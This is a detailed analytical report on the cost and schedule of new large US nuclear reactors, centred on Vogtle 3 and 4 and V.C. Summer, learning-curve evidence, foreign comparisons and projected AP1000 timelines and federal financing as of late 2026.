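The $35 billion is an estimate. *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000* (Shirvan, 2024) divides Georgia Power's total by the company's 45.7% share, which assumes that the other owners' financing costs were proportionally the same. Those owners are cooperatives and cities, which borrow on different terms, so the true total could easily be a billion or two higher or lower. Some published totals exceed $36 billion, which may be due to this difference or to costs each owner has outside the shared budget, such as Georgia Power's $273 million in property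 tax.

The cost rose by a factor of about 2.5 whether financing is excluded ($10 billion to $24.7 billion) or included ($14 billion to $35 billion). All these figures mix dollars from different years. Shirvan estimates that the owners spent $2,500 per kW before the first concrete was poured, $3,500 over the next five years and $5,000 over the last five. Converting each year's spending to 2024 dollars raises the overnight cost from $11,000 to about $15,000 per kW.

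Including financing, Shirvan's figure is $18,500 per kW in 2024 dollars. This may be too low, because financing adds only 23% to the overnight cost, while the totals in the table imply about 40%. The higher share is plausible for such a slow project, since the Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* puts interest over ten years of construction at 50% of the overnight cost, even at a 5% rate.

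At the 8% yearly charge and 90% capacity factor used earlier, $15,700 per kW comes to about $159 per MWh. Fuel and running costs add about $28, for a total of $187. That is more than twice the $70 to $80 that Amazon appears to be paying for Susquehanna's existing output. For an AI company, the ten years of construction would be a bigger obstacle than the price.

Georgia Power's customers paid for much of the project before it produced any electricity, because state law let the company charge them for financing and profit during construction. The average household would have paid $854 by completion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Under a 2023 settlement, the company can also recover $7.56 billion of its construction cost from customers. Its share of the $21.1 billion was about $9.6 billion, so its shareholders bear at least $2 billion. The federal government guaranteed about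 $12 billion in loans for the project, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

### Why construction went wrong

The builders started before the design was finished. The NRC had certified the AP1000 in 2006 and approved a revised version in 2011, but a certified design does not show every cable tray and pipe support that a construction crew needs. The licensing process was also new, and Vogtle was the first project to complete it. Owners used to obtain a construction permit first and an operating licence later, when the design was complete. The new process grants a single licence for both, so the design has to be settled before construction starts. Builders who then need to depart from the licensed design may have to ask the NRC for an amendment.

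Southern Nuclear asked for nearly 200 licence amendments. Spangler and colleagues found that the dates of 187 requests ran from 2012 to 2022, almost the whole construction period. The dates are good evidence that the design kept changing, but they don't show how much delay each request caused. Shirvan estimates that going through the new licensing process for the first time added 28 months and $1,600 per kW in 2024 dollars. He assumes that licence amendments caused most of the lost productivity, and the reliability of his estimate depends on that assumption.

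Prefabrication caused delays that it was supposed to prevent. An AP1000 consists of hundreds of large modules, which factories can make while other workers prepare the site. Cranes lower the modules, the heaviest of which weighs more than 1,000 tonnes, into the open building in a fixed order, so one late module can hold up everything after it. At the module factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, NRC inspectors found inadequate quality control, and the modules needed remedial work. The factory eventually stopped working on the project.

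The original estimates also assumed that many other companies would build the same reactor. Utilities applied for licences for seven two-unit AP1000 plants between 2007 and 2009. By August 2017 only Vogtle was left, so it could no longer share the costs of engineering, suppliers and training with other projects.

The Georgia Public Service Commission's monitors, who provide the best evidence on the years after the bankruptcy, blame most of the later overrun on Southern Nuclear's pursuit of dates it could not meet. They wrote that the schedule adopted in April 2019 had "a zero percent chance of ever being achieved". It assumed that construction would need no rework, although more than 60% of components were failing their tests. Southern Nuclear reported that the project was 77% complete when it had spent only 58% of the expected cost.

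Managers moved partly finished systems into testing to make the project appear on schedule. Crews would pull a single cable to one component so that testers could start on it, then damage it when they came back to install the rest. Managers also put off inspections while counting the work as done. Many of the faults inspectors later found were breaches of a rule that safety cables must be kept apart from each other and from ordinary wiring, so that one fire or flood cannot disable both a system and its backup. By March 2022, the backlog of electrical inspection reports had grown from about 20,000 to more than 25,000.

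The effect was largest between hot functional testing, when operators bring the plant to normal temperature and pressure without fuel, and the start of fuel loading. This stage typically takes six months at US plants but took 18 at Unit 3. In the 13 months to February 2022, the project spent $2.6 billion, but the estimated cost of finishing it rose by $0.2 billion.

Productivity was low even when workers had nothing to redo. Managers wanted to keep 13 weeks of fully planned work ready for the crews but never had more than six. They kept hiring anyway, so many of the extra workers stood idle. Absenteeism was four times the industry norm.

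These failures raised the construction cost from the $17.1 billion approved in 2018 to about $21.1 billion. The monitors attribute $1.7 billion of the increase to delay, since keeping the site running cost about $100 million a month while both units were unfinished. They attribute most of the other $2.3 billion to inefficient work and rework. COVID-19 played a small part, delaying the project by at most four months by Georgia Power's own estimate.

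The monitors worked for the commission's advocacy staff, who represented the public in the dispute over how much Georgia Power could charge, so they had some reason to stress the company's mistakes. But their forecasts were much more accurate than the company's. In June 2018, with no allowance for surprises, they expected unit 3 to start in the second half of 2022 and unit 4 a year later. Unit 3 started 7 to 11 months later than they forecast, and unit 4 was 4 to 8 months late, while Georgia Power missed its own dates by 20 and 17 months. Other commission staff testified that Georgia Power had "grossly under-estimated" the cost for the first ten years, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Vogtle Units 3 & 4 (VCM 23)* (2020).

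### What improved on unit 4

The U.S. Department of Energy estimates that Vogtle unit 4 cost 20% less than unit 3 and that the work was about 30% more efficient. If the 20% applies to the whole $24.7 billion cost of the two units, unit 3 cost about $12,300 per kW and unit 4 about $9,800. Some of that difference may not come from lessons learned on unit 3, because the first unit of a pair tends to carry the cost of engineering, training and shared buildings.

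Unit 4 improved on unit 3 most clearly near the end of construction. Hot functional testing took 94 days on unit 3 and 42 on unit 4, according to Capitol Beat. Unit 4 loaded fuel about five months after that testing began, compared with 18 months for unit 3. The Georgia Public Service Commission's monitors say managers corrected many of their earlier mistakes. For example, they began requiring testers to get senior approval before taking over an unfinished part of a system.

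Vogtle units 3 and 4 both took 10 years and 5 months from first concrete to commercial operation. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* gives a 50% reduction in construction time between the two units, which would fit some of the tests but not the whole project. Spangler and colleagues compared the time between ten milestones and found no consistent improvement. They point out that the units shared a workforce, so problems on unit 3 also delayed unit 4. The dates therefore don't rule out learning, since workers may have needed fewer hours for a task on unit 4 but waited longer to begin it.

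### How much would carry over to a new site

Shirvan estimates how much less the next pair of AP1000s would cost if its builders avoided some of Vogtle's problems. The table's last column is a judgement about which savings a different site could expect.

| Reason for the saving | $ per kW (2024 dollars) | At a new site |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing process completed once | 1,600 | Mostly |
| More experienced workers and managers | 1,500 | Only if they return |
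| Complete design and work plans | 1,000 | Yes, if the design stays the same |
| More reliable suppliers | 700 | Partly, if they stay in business |
| General learning from repetition | 700 | Partly |
| Site with existing reactors, and a shorter schedule | 600 | Little |
| No change of contractor through bankruptcy | 500 | Yes, with a sound contractor |

The savings add up to about $6,700 per kW before rounding, which would cut the overnight cost of another pair of reactors at Vogtle from $15,000 to $8,300. Building at a site without reactors would cost at least $1,000 more, or $9,300. Shirvan adds up to 25% for unexpected costs, which gives a range of $9,300 to $11,625. That is 22 to 38% cheaper than Vogtle, but still more expensive than Vogtle's original estimate, which is about $7,000 after adjusting for inflation.

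He expects construction to take 80 to 96 months, or roughly seven to eight years. That would be a clear improvement on Vogtle, but still about four times as long as a large data centre takes to build.

Later projects can still use Vogtle's finished design and approved amendments, but its workers' experience fades with time. The project trained more than 30,000 workers and employed 9,000 at its peak, and by December 2026 more than two and a half years had passed since unit 4 opened. Shirvan had already reduced his estimate of the savings from experience because the project had lasted over a decade and the next one would have different contractors. A longer gap makes those savings less likely. The finished design will also save less if a new owner changes it or the NRC requires changes.

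### V.C. Summer

South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G), then part of SCANA, and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper signed their $9.8 billion contract with Westinghouse in 2008. Workers poured the first concrete for unit 2 on 9 March 2013, three days before Vogtle 3, and for unit 3 that November. The owners expected to start the reactors in 2017 and 2018.

V.C. Summer had the same designer and the same module problems as Vogtle, and its owners knew about the trouble early. Bechtel reviewed the project for them and reported in 2016 that the design was "often not constructible". It also found that the schedule lacked detail, that nobody had clear authority to make decisions, and that morale was low.

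Westinghouse's bankruptcy in March 2017 ended the fixed-price contract and exposed the owners to further overruns. They had spent over $9 billion, and Spangler and colleagues report that finishing the reactors could have raised the total to $24 billion and taken until 2023. The remaining $15 billion would have come to about $6,700 per kW, well above the original price of the whole project. The owners abandoned both units on 31 July 2017, when Unit 2 had reached reactor vessel installation. There are now plans to finish both.

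Customers paid much of the cost. A state law allowed SCE&G to raise its rates during construction, so customers had paid for the reactors for years before the owners stopped building them. They continued to pay after Dominion Energy bought SCANA in 2019. Santee Cooper has no shareholders to absorb losses, so its customers had to cover what it could not recover elsewhere. Toshiba paid a settlement for this project too. SCANA's former chief executive later pleaded guilty to fraud for misleading the public about the project's progress.

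Spangler and colleagues think Vogtle survived the same bankruptcy because its owners, the state regulator and the federal government were willing to take on more of the risk. Georgia Power also repeatedly justified continuing by comparing the cost of *finishing* Vogtle with the full cost of a new gas plant. That comparison is sound, since money already spent can't be recovered, but only if the estimate of the remaining cost is realistic. In April 2019 Southern Nuclear estimated that it needed another $7.2 billion. The Georgia Public Service Commission's monitors say the same work ended up costing about $11.2 billion, and they believe a gas plant would have been much cheaper over its whole life.

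### Watts Bar 2 and the size of the sample

The only other US reactor completed this century is Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee. TVA began building it in 1973, stopped in 1985, resumed in 2007 and brought it into commercial operation in October 2016. According to Shirvan, it cost more than twice its budget and finished over three years late, as did Vogtle 3 and 4. The design was old and TVA had built much of the plant decades earlier, so the project's cost is a poor guide to what an entirely new reactor would cost.

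The recent record therefore consists of three completed reactors and two abandoned ones. The four AP1000s among them had the same designer, began construction within nine months of each other and were affected by the same bankruptcy, so they are closer to one independent case than to four. All of these reactors were beside existing ones, so the record contains no measured cost for a site without a reactor.

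Average costs based only on finished plants leave out the money spent on abandoned ones. Vogtle's construction cost of $24.7 billion works out to about $11,100 per kilowatt of completed capacity. Including the $9 billion spent on V.C. Summer's two abandoned reactors raises this to roughly $15,000. Two projects are too few to reliably forecast the cost of the next one or the share of future reactors that will be abandoned.

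## What drives the cost of a new reactor, and whether repetition lowers it

Vogtle cost about $11,100 per kW to build. There is evidence that the money went both on mistakes that a later builder can avoid and on work that every new plant requires. If most of it went on mistakes, the next US reactors could be much cheaper, but otherwise only a little cheaper.

### Where the money goes

Engineers divide overnight cost into direct and indirect costs. *Direct costs* cover factory-made equipment such as the reactor vessel and turbine, materials such as steel and concrete, and the wages of the workers who install them. *Indirect costs* cover engineering, supervision, purchasing, temporary buildings and testing. The owner also pays for site preparation, cooling and extra transmission equipment. According to Shirvan, these owner's costs made up 14% of Vogtle's overnight cost.

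Labour is the largest cost in building a reactor. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, cite a federal cost model of a typical large US reactor completed in 1987. Labour, including engineers and supervisors, made up roughly two thirds of the cost, and materials made up the rest. They presume that labour's share is even larger now.

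Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied how these costs grew. They took 61 cost accounts from the same federal database for a plant with one type of Westinghouse reactor, and compared 1976 with 1987. For each account they calculated:

share of the increase = rise in the account's cost ÷ rise in the plant's total cost

Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase and direct costs for 28%. The biggest contributors were engineering offices, site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The reactor design had not changed. The database's compilers blamed new safety rules, designs that kept changing during construction, rework and low morale, but did not measure how much each contributed.

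Site workers also became less productive. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that nuclear crews installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%, while productivity in the wider construction industry fell by about 14%. In interviews from the period, craft workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little room or had to wait for another crew. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost-estimating guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly, so any estimate based on those guidelines would have been too low.

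Design changes can also add cost. The AP1000 has a steel containment vessel inside a separate concrete building, so that air flowing between them can cool the reactor in an accident without pumps. In older plants the steel and concrete supported each other, but the AP1000's steel has to stand alone and is five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the direct cost of the containment more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and 80% of the increase came after 1987. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety inspections and procedures that slowed work on site. The full effect of safety requirements is probably larger, because they count the thicker steel as research and development, though it was partly for safety. The containment made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's total direct cost in 1976 and 1987, so its cost increase can't represent that of the whole plant.

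Execution made a large difference even among similar plants of the same period. The federal database has two versions of a 1,144 MW reactor entering service in 1987, one for a well-run project and one for a project with median experience:

| Project | Overnight cost (1987 dollars) | Per kW | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | $1.46 billion | $1,270 | 72 months |
| Median | $2.53 billion | $2,210 | 98 months |

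Forsyth and colleagues modelled the cost gap between a median reactor project and a well-run one, including interest. They attribute 48% of the gap to rework, 30% to low productivity, 18% to extra financing and 4% to late supplies. These shares depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, they set the median project's productivity at 75% of the well-run project's because Vogtle had needed about a third more hours than planned.

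One mistake can be expensive because it also delays other work. If a supplier finds an error in a drawing and sends it back to the designer, the owner has to pay for the engineers' corrections, the factory's lost time and the site crews waiting for the part. The owner also pays interest for longer on everything already built.

### How delay raises the cost

If an owner spends a total overnight cost *C* in equal yearly amounts over *T* years and pays interest at rate *r*, the cost at completion is:

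cost at completion = C × ((1 + r)^T − 1) ÷ (r × T)

Take an overnight cost of $10,000 per kW, an interest rate of 8% and five years of construction. The owner spends $2,000 at the end of each year. The first payment gathers interest for four years and grows to $2,721, while the last gathers none. The five payments come to about $11,700. Over ten years, the same $10,000 becomes about $14,500. (Spending the money throughout each year, as in the earlier $8,000 example, would raise both results by about 4%.)

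Repaying that sum over 40 years at 8% takes a yearly charge of 8.39%. At a capacity factor of 92%, each kW produces 8.06 MWh a year:

| Construction time | Cost at completion per kW | Yearly charge per kW | Capital cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $11,700 | $984 | $122 |
| 10 years | $14,500 | $1,215 | $151 |

The extra five years add $29 per MWh even with no additional construction work. A real delay costs more, because the site's running costs also continue.

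The interest rate matters even more than the delay. At 4%, the five-year plant's capital cost would be $68 per MWh instead of $122. The Jain Family Institute's *Financing the Energy Transition* (2024) finds that lowering the cost of capital by 0.4 percentage points cuts the total cost of nuclear power by roughly 4%. Adding Vogtle's running costs of $28 per MWh to the five-year example gives the same result. Federal loans can therefore make a reactor much cheaper even if they don't change how it is built.

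### What a learning curve predicts

Companies usually get better at making something as they make more of it. A *learning curve* expresses this as a fixed percentage saving, the learning rate *L*, each time the total number built doubles:

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(log₂(1 − L))

The table shows the cost of later units as a percentage of the first. A negative learning rate means that costs rise.

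| Learning rate | 2nd unit | 4th unit | 10th unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 72% | 58% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 84% |
| −10% | 110% | 121% | 137% |

If the cost of a reactor falls by 10% each time the number built doubles, the tenth reactor costs about 30% less than the first. The savings then slow down, because each doubling takes twice as many reactors as the one before. Halving the cost would take about 96 reactors, slightly more than the United States operates today.

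Planners mostly assume rates in this range. Eash-Gates and colleagues found published assumptions of 1 to 10% and an international guideline of 6% for designs with more than 8 GW already built. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of future fusion costs, cites historical rates of 2 to 15% for fission, depending on country and design, but notes that other research found rising costs.

### Rising costs in the United States and France

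In the US, by contrast, costs rose as more reactors were built. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated a learning rate of −115% from the overnight costs of 107 plants, meaning costs more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Averages over many designs could hide savings within one design, so they also looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 GW built. Costs rose for all four, and the first plant was the cheapest in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

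This is strong evidence that repetition does not automatically lower costs, but it does not show that repetition raised them. Safety rules, wages and plant sizes changed over the same years, and a learning rate calculated this way includes the effects of all three. Plants with the same reactor also differed in other ways, because each utility chose its own engineers and builders.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus made the best-known case for a more hopeful reading in 2016. They collected overnight costs for 58% of the reactors built worldwide and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, raised several objections:

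- Overnight costs leave out interest, so they hide much of the damage from longer construction. Interest made up about 65% of the total cost of US plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from 35% a decade earlier, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues.
- The early US savings came partly from demonstration reactors of no more than a couple of hundred MW, which say little about reactors of 1,000 MW.
- The French data left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including that and the full interest raises the cost of the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion.
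- South Korea was the only country where costs fell in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit.

The critics are right that costs rose in almost every country after about 1970. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in seven countries fell quickly until the late 1960s or 1970s and then rose. But Lovering and colleagues' narrower claim that a rise is not inevitable still holds, because one country with falling costs is enough to show it. They also warned against expecting any single learning rate, and Koomey and colleagues agree that the trend depends on each country's institutions.

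### What other countries have paid

China is a second exception, according to Liu, He and colleagues (2025) in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since.

The table compares recent projects. The costs are in dollars from different years and include different items, so only large differences are meaningful. The CAP1000 is China's version of the AP1000, and the CAP1400 is a larger reactor developed from it. The APR1400 is a South Korean design, and the EPR is a French-German one of about 1,600 MW.

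| Project | Design | Cost per kW | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | AP1000 | $11,100 | 10.4 years |
| Sanmen 1 and 2, China | AP1000 | $2,440; about $3,150 in total spending | 8.9–9.4 years |
| Lianjiang 1 and 2, China | CAP1000 | $2,400, estimate | about 4.7 years planned for unit 1 |
| Shidao Bay II-1, China | CAP1400 | $2,400, estimate | 5.4 years to grid connection |
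| Recent reactors, South Korea | APR1400 | about $2,200, official estimate | about 8–10 years |
| Barakah 1–4, United Arab Emirates | APR1400 | about $4,600–6,000 with financing | 8.4–9.1 years |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | about $7,500 | 17.7 years |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | over $10,000 | 17 years to grid connection |
| Hinkley Point C, United Kingdom | EPR | about $14,500–16,000, estimate | more than 10 years, unfinished |

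China's first four AP1000s took nearly as long as Vogtle. They needed design revisions, and the main coolant pumps had to be redesigned and retested. Spangler and colleagues found that crews building the next series, the CAP1000s, reached major construction steps in about half the time. They put the top on the containment vessel after an average of 797 days, compared with 1,641 in the first series. At that point, however, none of the CAP1000s had reached the final testing stage, where Vogtle 3 lost a year. The completed CAP1400 is better evidence because it went through every stage. It connected to the grid in 5.4 years, compared with a plan of 4.7 years to operation.

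China's savings have more to do with suppliers than with repetition. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to replacing imports, since some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as foreign ones. China had about ten reactors in the mid-2000s and 58 in 2024. At a 10% learning rate, that growth should have cut costs by almost a quarter, but they stayed level. Savings from learning may have offset the cost of the safety features that China added after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Even so, the record is better evidence that steady construction prevents cost increases than that it keeps lowering costs.

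**South Korea and Barakah.** South Korea built its earlier 1,000 MW reactors in about five years each, one pair after another. Its first APR1400, Shin Kori 3, took eight years, partly because the builders had to replace safety cables whose test certificates had been forged. The same Korean group then built four APR1400s at Barakah. The first was due in 2017 and began commercial operation in April 2021, although Rhodium Group describes the project as on time. Construction of that unit was essentially complete in 2018, but the operator needed two more years to prepare its staff and obtain a licence. Each of the four reactors took about the same time, so repetition did not shorten the time per reactor, but it did let the builders start a new one roughly every year and finish all four within 12 years.

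The European EPRs Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3 were each supposed to take about five years, but both began with an unfinished design and a supply chain that had built little for years. Liu and colleagues first put recent French construction at more than $4,000 per kW, and later noted that France's Court of Auditors had arrived at over $10,000. Hinkley Point C should have benefited from both projects, but its owner, EDF, made about 7,000 design changes to satisfy British rules, and these added a lot of steel and concrete. By January 2024, EDF's cost estimate had risen from £18 billion to between £31 billion and £34 billion, in 2015 prices. Building a design again in another country, with changes and a new workforce, can therefore save very little.

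Low Chinese and Korean costs also reflect lower wages, state-backed loans and exchange rates, none of which a US builder can copy. Rhodium Group estimates the full cost of electricity from new reactors at $180 per MWh in the United States, $81 in China and $66 in South Korea. Its $100 estimate for France uses 2020 data and looks too low given the cost of the Flamanville reactor.

### The conditions that went with lower costs

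A 2015 study by Berthélemy and Rangel, cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, found that standard designs lowered costs in both the United States and France, while design innovation raised them. The US industry never standardised much. In Axios' *Factory-built nuclear reactors can cut costs, think tank says* (2026), Jessica Lovering described its history as "20 different reactors being built all at once" by different people and utilities.

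Forsyth and colleagues cite an EIA analysis of 67 US reactors, in which overnight costs were 35% lower where the utility managed construction itself. Only 18 of the reactors were in that group, and utilities that manage their own construction may be more capable to begin with. The EIA also found clear savings from builders' experience only in that group. One possible reason is that outside contractors also became more efficient but kept the savings as profit.

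China started building nine CAP1000 reactors between June 2022 and February 2025 and has plans for more than 60 others. Continuous orders let workers move from one site to the next, and a factory that invests in new equipment can expect to use it many times. State companies also share lessons between projects, which private competitors have less reason to do.

The United States now has a finished AP1000 design, a licensing process that one owner has completed, and two running reactors to copy. It has neither one company to build every reactor nor a continuous series of projects. Rhodium Group thinks AP1000 costs would level off only after 12 to 20 reactors, and that several owners will probably have to place the orders to share the risk. Having several owners makes it harder to keep the design and the workforce the same.

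### What the next AP1000 might cost

Shirvan's 2024 estimate for another pair of reactors at Vogtle is $8,300 per kW. It falls to $7,500 for four reactors, because they could share more of the owner's costs. The estimated cost after many repetitions, which engineers call *nth of a kind*, is $4,625 per kW.

In a newer estimate from 2025, Spangler and colleagues treat each two-reactor plant as one step, with Vogtle as the first, and assume moderate progress at new sites. The last column below uses the same 8% interest rate, 40-year repayment and 92% capacity factor as above, and includes $28 for fuel and running costs.

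| Estimate | Overnight cost per kW | Construction time | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirvan, next pair at Vogtle | $8,300–10,375 | 80–96 months | $137–172 |
| Shirvan, next pair at a new site | $9,300–11,625 | 80–96 months | $150–189 |
| Spangler and colleagues, second plant | $10,000 | 7 years | $161 |
| Spangler and colleagues, third plant | $7,800 | 6 years | $127 |
| Spangler and colleagues, fourth plant | $6,200 | 5.5 years | $105 |

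The agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it appears because they are not fully independent. Shirvan is a co-author of the newer study, which takes its target costs from his earlier work. Rhodium Group's estimate of $95 per MWh for the next two AP1000s, after tax credits, also uses MIT data.

The decline from $10,000 to $6,200 is much steeper than ordinary learning would produce. Spangler and colleagues start from Vogtle's cost in 2024 dollars, excluding the effects of the bankruptcy and COVID-19, of about $14,400 per kW. At a 10% learning rate, the fourth plant would still cost about $11,700. They project a larger reduction by assuming that builders stop making Vogtle's mistakes. Of the eventual 64% saving, 35 percentage points come from eliminating rework, 16 from better productivity and only 13 from experience and standardisation.

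That assumption has some precedent. Well-run US projects of the 1980s cost about $5,830 per kW in 2024 dollars, and the fourth plant would only need to come close to that. But the median project of that time cost far more, and Eash-Gates and colleagues found no US design whose costs fell as owners built more of it. Spangler and colleagues call their figures academic and unsuitable for investment decisions. They also say the savings depend on building without long gaps. In a more optimistic version of their model, based on China's experience, the cost falls by 60% at the second plant, but they consider this unlikely in the United States.

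The estimates have also risen. In 2022 MIT estimated that the next AP1000 would cost $4,300 per kW and the tenth $2,900, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 remains attractive option for US market, says MIT*. Those figures were in 2018 dollars and excluded the owner's costs. On the same basis as the 2024 estimate of $6,800, the $4,300 becomes about $5,300, so the real increase was a little over a quarter. The 2022 study allowed for a cost as high as $6,800 in 2018 dollars if pandemic-era prices persisted, as they largely have.

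Subsidies could bring the price closer to what data centre companies pay now. Shirvan estimates that electricity from a new site would cost $92–112 per MWh with a 30% tax credit and a federal loan, while Amazon appears to be paying $70–80 at Susquehanna. But Shirvan's figure is an average over 80 years, including 50 years of cheap electricity after the owner has repaid the construction cost. A technology company with a 20-year contract would be buying during the expensive years, so either it pays more than the average or someone else has to cover part of the cost until later.

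## Planned large reactors and the earliest date they could run

At the start of December 2026, nobody was building a large reactor in the United States, and no owner had committed the money to build one, a step called the *final investment decision*. An AP1000 reactor whose owner made that decision now could start running in about 2035 if every step went well, but 2039 is more likely.

### From the decision to first concrete

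The owner starts by finding a site, partners and customers for the electricity. Engineers then drill into the ground, study the risk of floods and earthquakes, and normally collect at least a year of weather records for the licence application. This work goes faster beside existing reactors, where much of the information is already on file.

The next step, the NRC's review, took 47 months for Vogtle, and Duke Energy waited nine years for its licences at W.S. Lee, a site in South Carolina. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to rewrite its rules to match. The agency published proposed rules in 2026 but has not yet licensed an AP1000 on the new timetable. The deadline also does little for applicants that file incomplete applications or change their plans during the review.

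A certified design shortens the review because the NRC does not re-examine the design for each site. On 14 October the agency announced that it had renewed the AP1000's certification until 2066, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). The renewed version included changes from nearly 200 licence amendments at Vogtle, so later applicants would not need separate approval for them.

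The NRC withdrew that renewal on 4 December after receiving an objection to a companion proposal, EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* reports. The agency can still adopt the new version after dealing with the objection. Meanwhile, applicants can use the old certificate, which has years left to run. Westinghouse needed an NRC exemption in July to apply for renewal so early, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026). The withdrawal is therefore more likely to create some paperwork for the next applicant than to block that applicant.

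A few owners could skip most of the licensing step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists eight reactors with a licence to build and operate. Two are the finished units at Vogtle. Four are AP1000s whose construction has not started, two at W.S. Lee and two at Turkey Point in Florida. The other two are a different design.

Some reactor parts can take as long to obtain as the licence. Only a few factories can make the heavy forgings for reactor vessels, and owners often have to order them years before installation. If a vessel takes four years to make and crews need it two years after the first concrete is poured, ordering it on the day of the pour would delay them by two years. Ordering it two years before the pour would avoid the delay, and ordering it even earlier would save no more time.

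Owners can also clear and excavate the site during the review, at their own risk. At Vogtle, first concrete still came 13 months after the licence.

### A fast, a middle and a slow case

The table adds up the months needed for each step of an AP1000 project if the owner decides to build in December 2026. All three cases assume that the owner orders components early enough.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow | Evidence for the fast figure |
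|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site, customer and application | 12 | 18 | 19 | Assumption |
| NRC review | 18 | 30 | 47 | Promised |
| Licence to first concrete | 6 | 12 | 13 | Assumption |
| Construction up to hot functional testing | 53 | 75 | 98 | Roughly achieved in China |
| Testing and start-up | 13 | 13 | 27 | Achieved at Vogtle 4 |
| **Total** | **102** | **148** | **204** | |
| **Commercial operation** | **mid-2035** | **spring 2039** | **end of 2043** | |

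The slow case assumes a new reactor would take as long as Vogtle 3 did, counted from its first application. A new owner should be able to avoid some of the delay that Vogtle's unrealistic schedules caused.

The middle case assumes that construction and testing take 88 months, the midpoint of Shirvan's estimate of 80 to 96 months. It also assumes that the NRC misses its 18-month deadline by a year but is still much quicker than it was at Vogtle.

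The fast case allows five and a half years for construction and testing, about as long as China's first CAP1400 took to reach the grid. No US builder has built a large reactor nearly that fast this century. The NRC would also have to meet its deadline at the first attempt. Each figure is possible on its own, but a project is unlikely to achieve all of them.

An owner that already has a licence can skip the review, which brings the fast case forward to the end of 2033 and the middle case to autumn 2036. Duke expects its first 1,100 to 1,200 MW of new nuclear capacity in 2037, close to the middle case, according to *Duke Energy Makes a Big Nuclear Power Play* (Folks, 2026). That could be a large reactor at W.S. Lee, where Duke's licences are still active, or the first of up to six small reactors in North Carolina.

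On the same estimates, the federal aim of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030 would be hard to meet. A project without a licence would pour its first concrete at the end of 2029 in the fast case and at the end of 2031 in the middle case. The four licensed AP1000s could start sooner, but the other six would have to keep close to the fast case. Even if the government achieved its aim, the ten reactors would supply about 11 GW, most of it after 2035.

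### What the federal government has promised

The Department of Energy's offer is the most detailed. In June 2026 it conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans for the long-lead items of up to ten AP1000s, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). It works like this:

1. Westinghouse and a utility or energy company set up a jointly owned project with two reactors at one site. There can be up to five of these projects.
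2. Each partner commits $500 million of its own money, or $1 billion per project.
3. The project can then draw on a federal loan and buy the components from Westinghouse at a fixed price.

Westinghouse has letters of intent from seven possible partners, all with sites in mind, but the letters do not oblige anyone to build. The companies also have to meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before the department signs the final loan documents.

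Each project would get $4.5 billion, made up of an average loan of $3.5 billion and $1 billion from the partners. That would cover a fifth of the cost of two AP1000s, which is about $22 billion before interest at $10,000 per kW. The owners would have to finance the rest.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Westinghouse both say that buying early could save up to three years. That saving applies to an owner that would otherwise have waited for its licence before ordering anything. The table above already includes it, because the table assumes early orders.

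The Department of Commerce made an earlier and larger promise in October 2025, when it announced a partnership with Westinghouse's owners, Cameco and Brookfield, to build at least $80 billion of reactors. Cameco described the term sheet as binding, but it mainly settles the government's reward, a share of Westinghouse's profits that the government would receive once it had made a final investment decision and signed contracts for the full $80 billion. The partners did not name any plants. At about $11 billion each, the money would pay for roughly seven AP1000s.

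### The Korean framework

On 30 September 2026 the United States and South Korea announced a plan for six AP1000s and two South Korean APR1400s. Investments that South Korea promised in its US trade deal would fund the reactors. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) gives the budget as $100 billion in overnight cost and $20 billion in contingency reserves.

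The eight reactors would total about 9.4 GW, so the overnight cost is roughly $10,600 per kW, or $12,800 with the whole reserve. The lower figure is within Shirvan's range of $9,300 to $11,625 for the next pair of AP1000s at a new site. The governments do not seem to expect costs to fall much as more reactors are built. Spangler and colleagues project that the next three pairs would average $8,000 per kW, about a quarter less than the $10,600 in the Korean budget. Inflation may explain part of the gap, because the projection is in 2024 dollars and the budget covers spending well into the 2030s.

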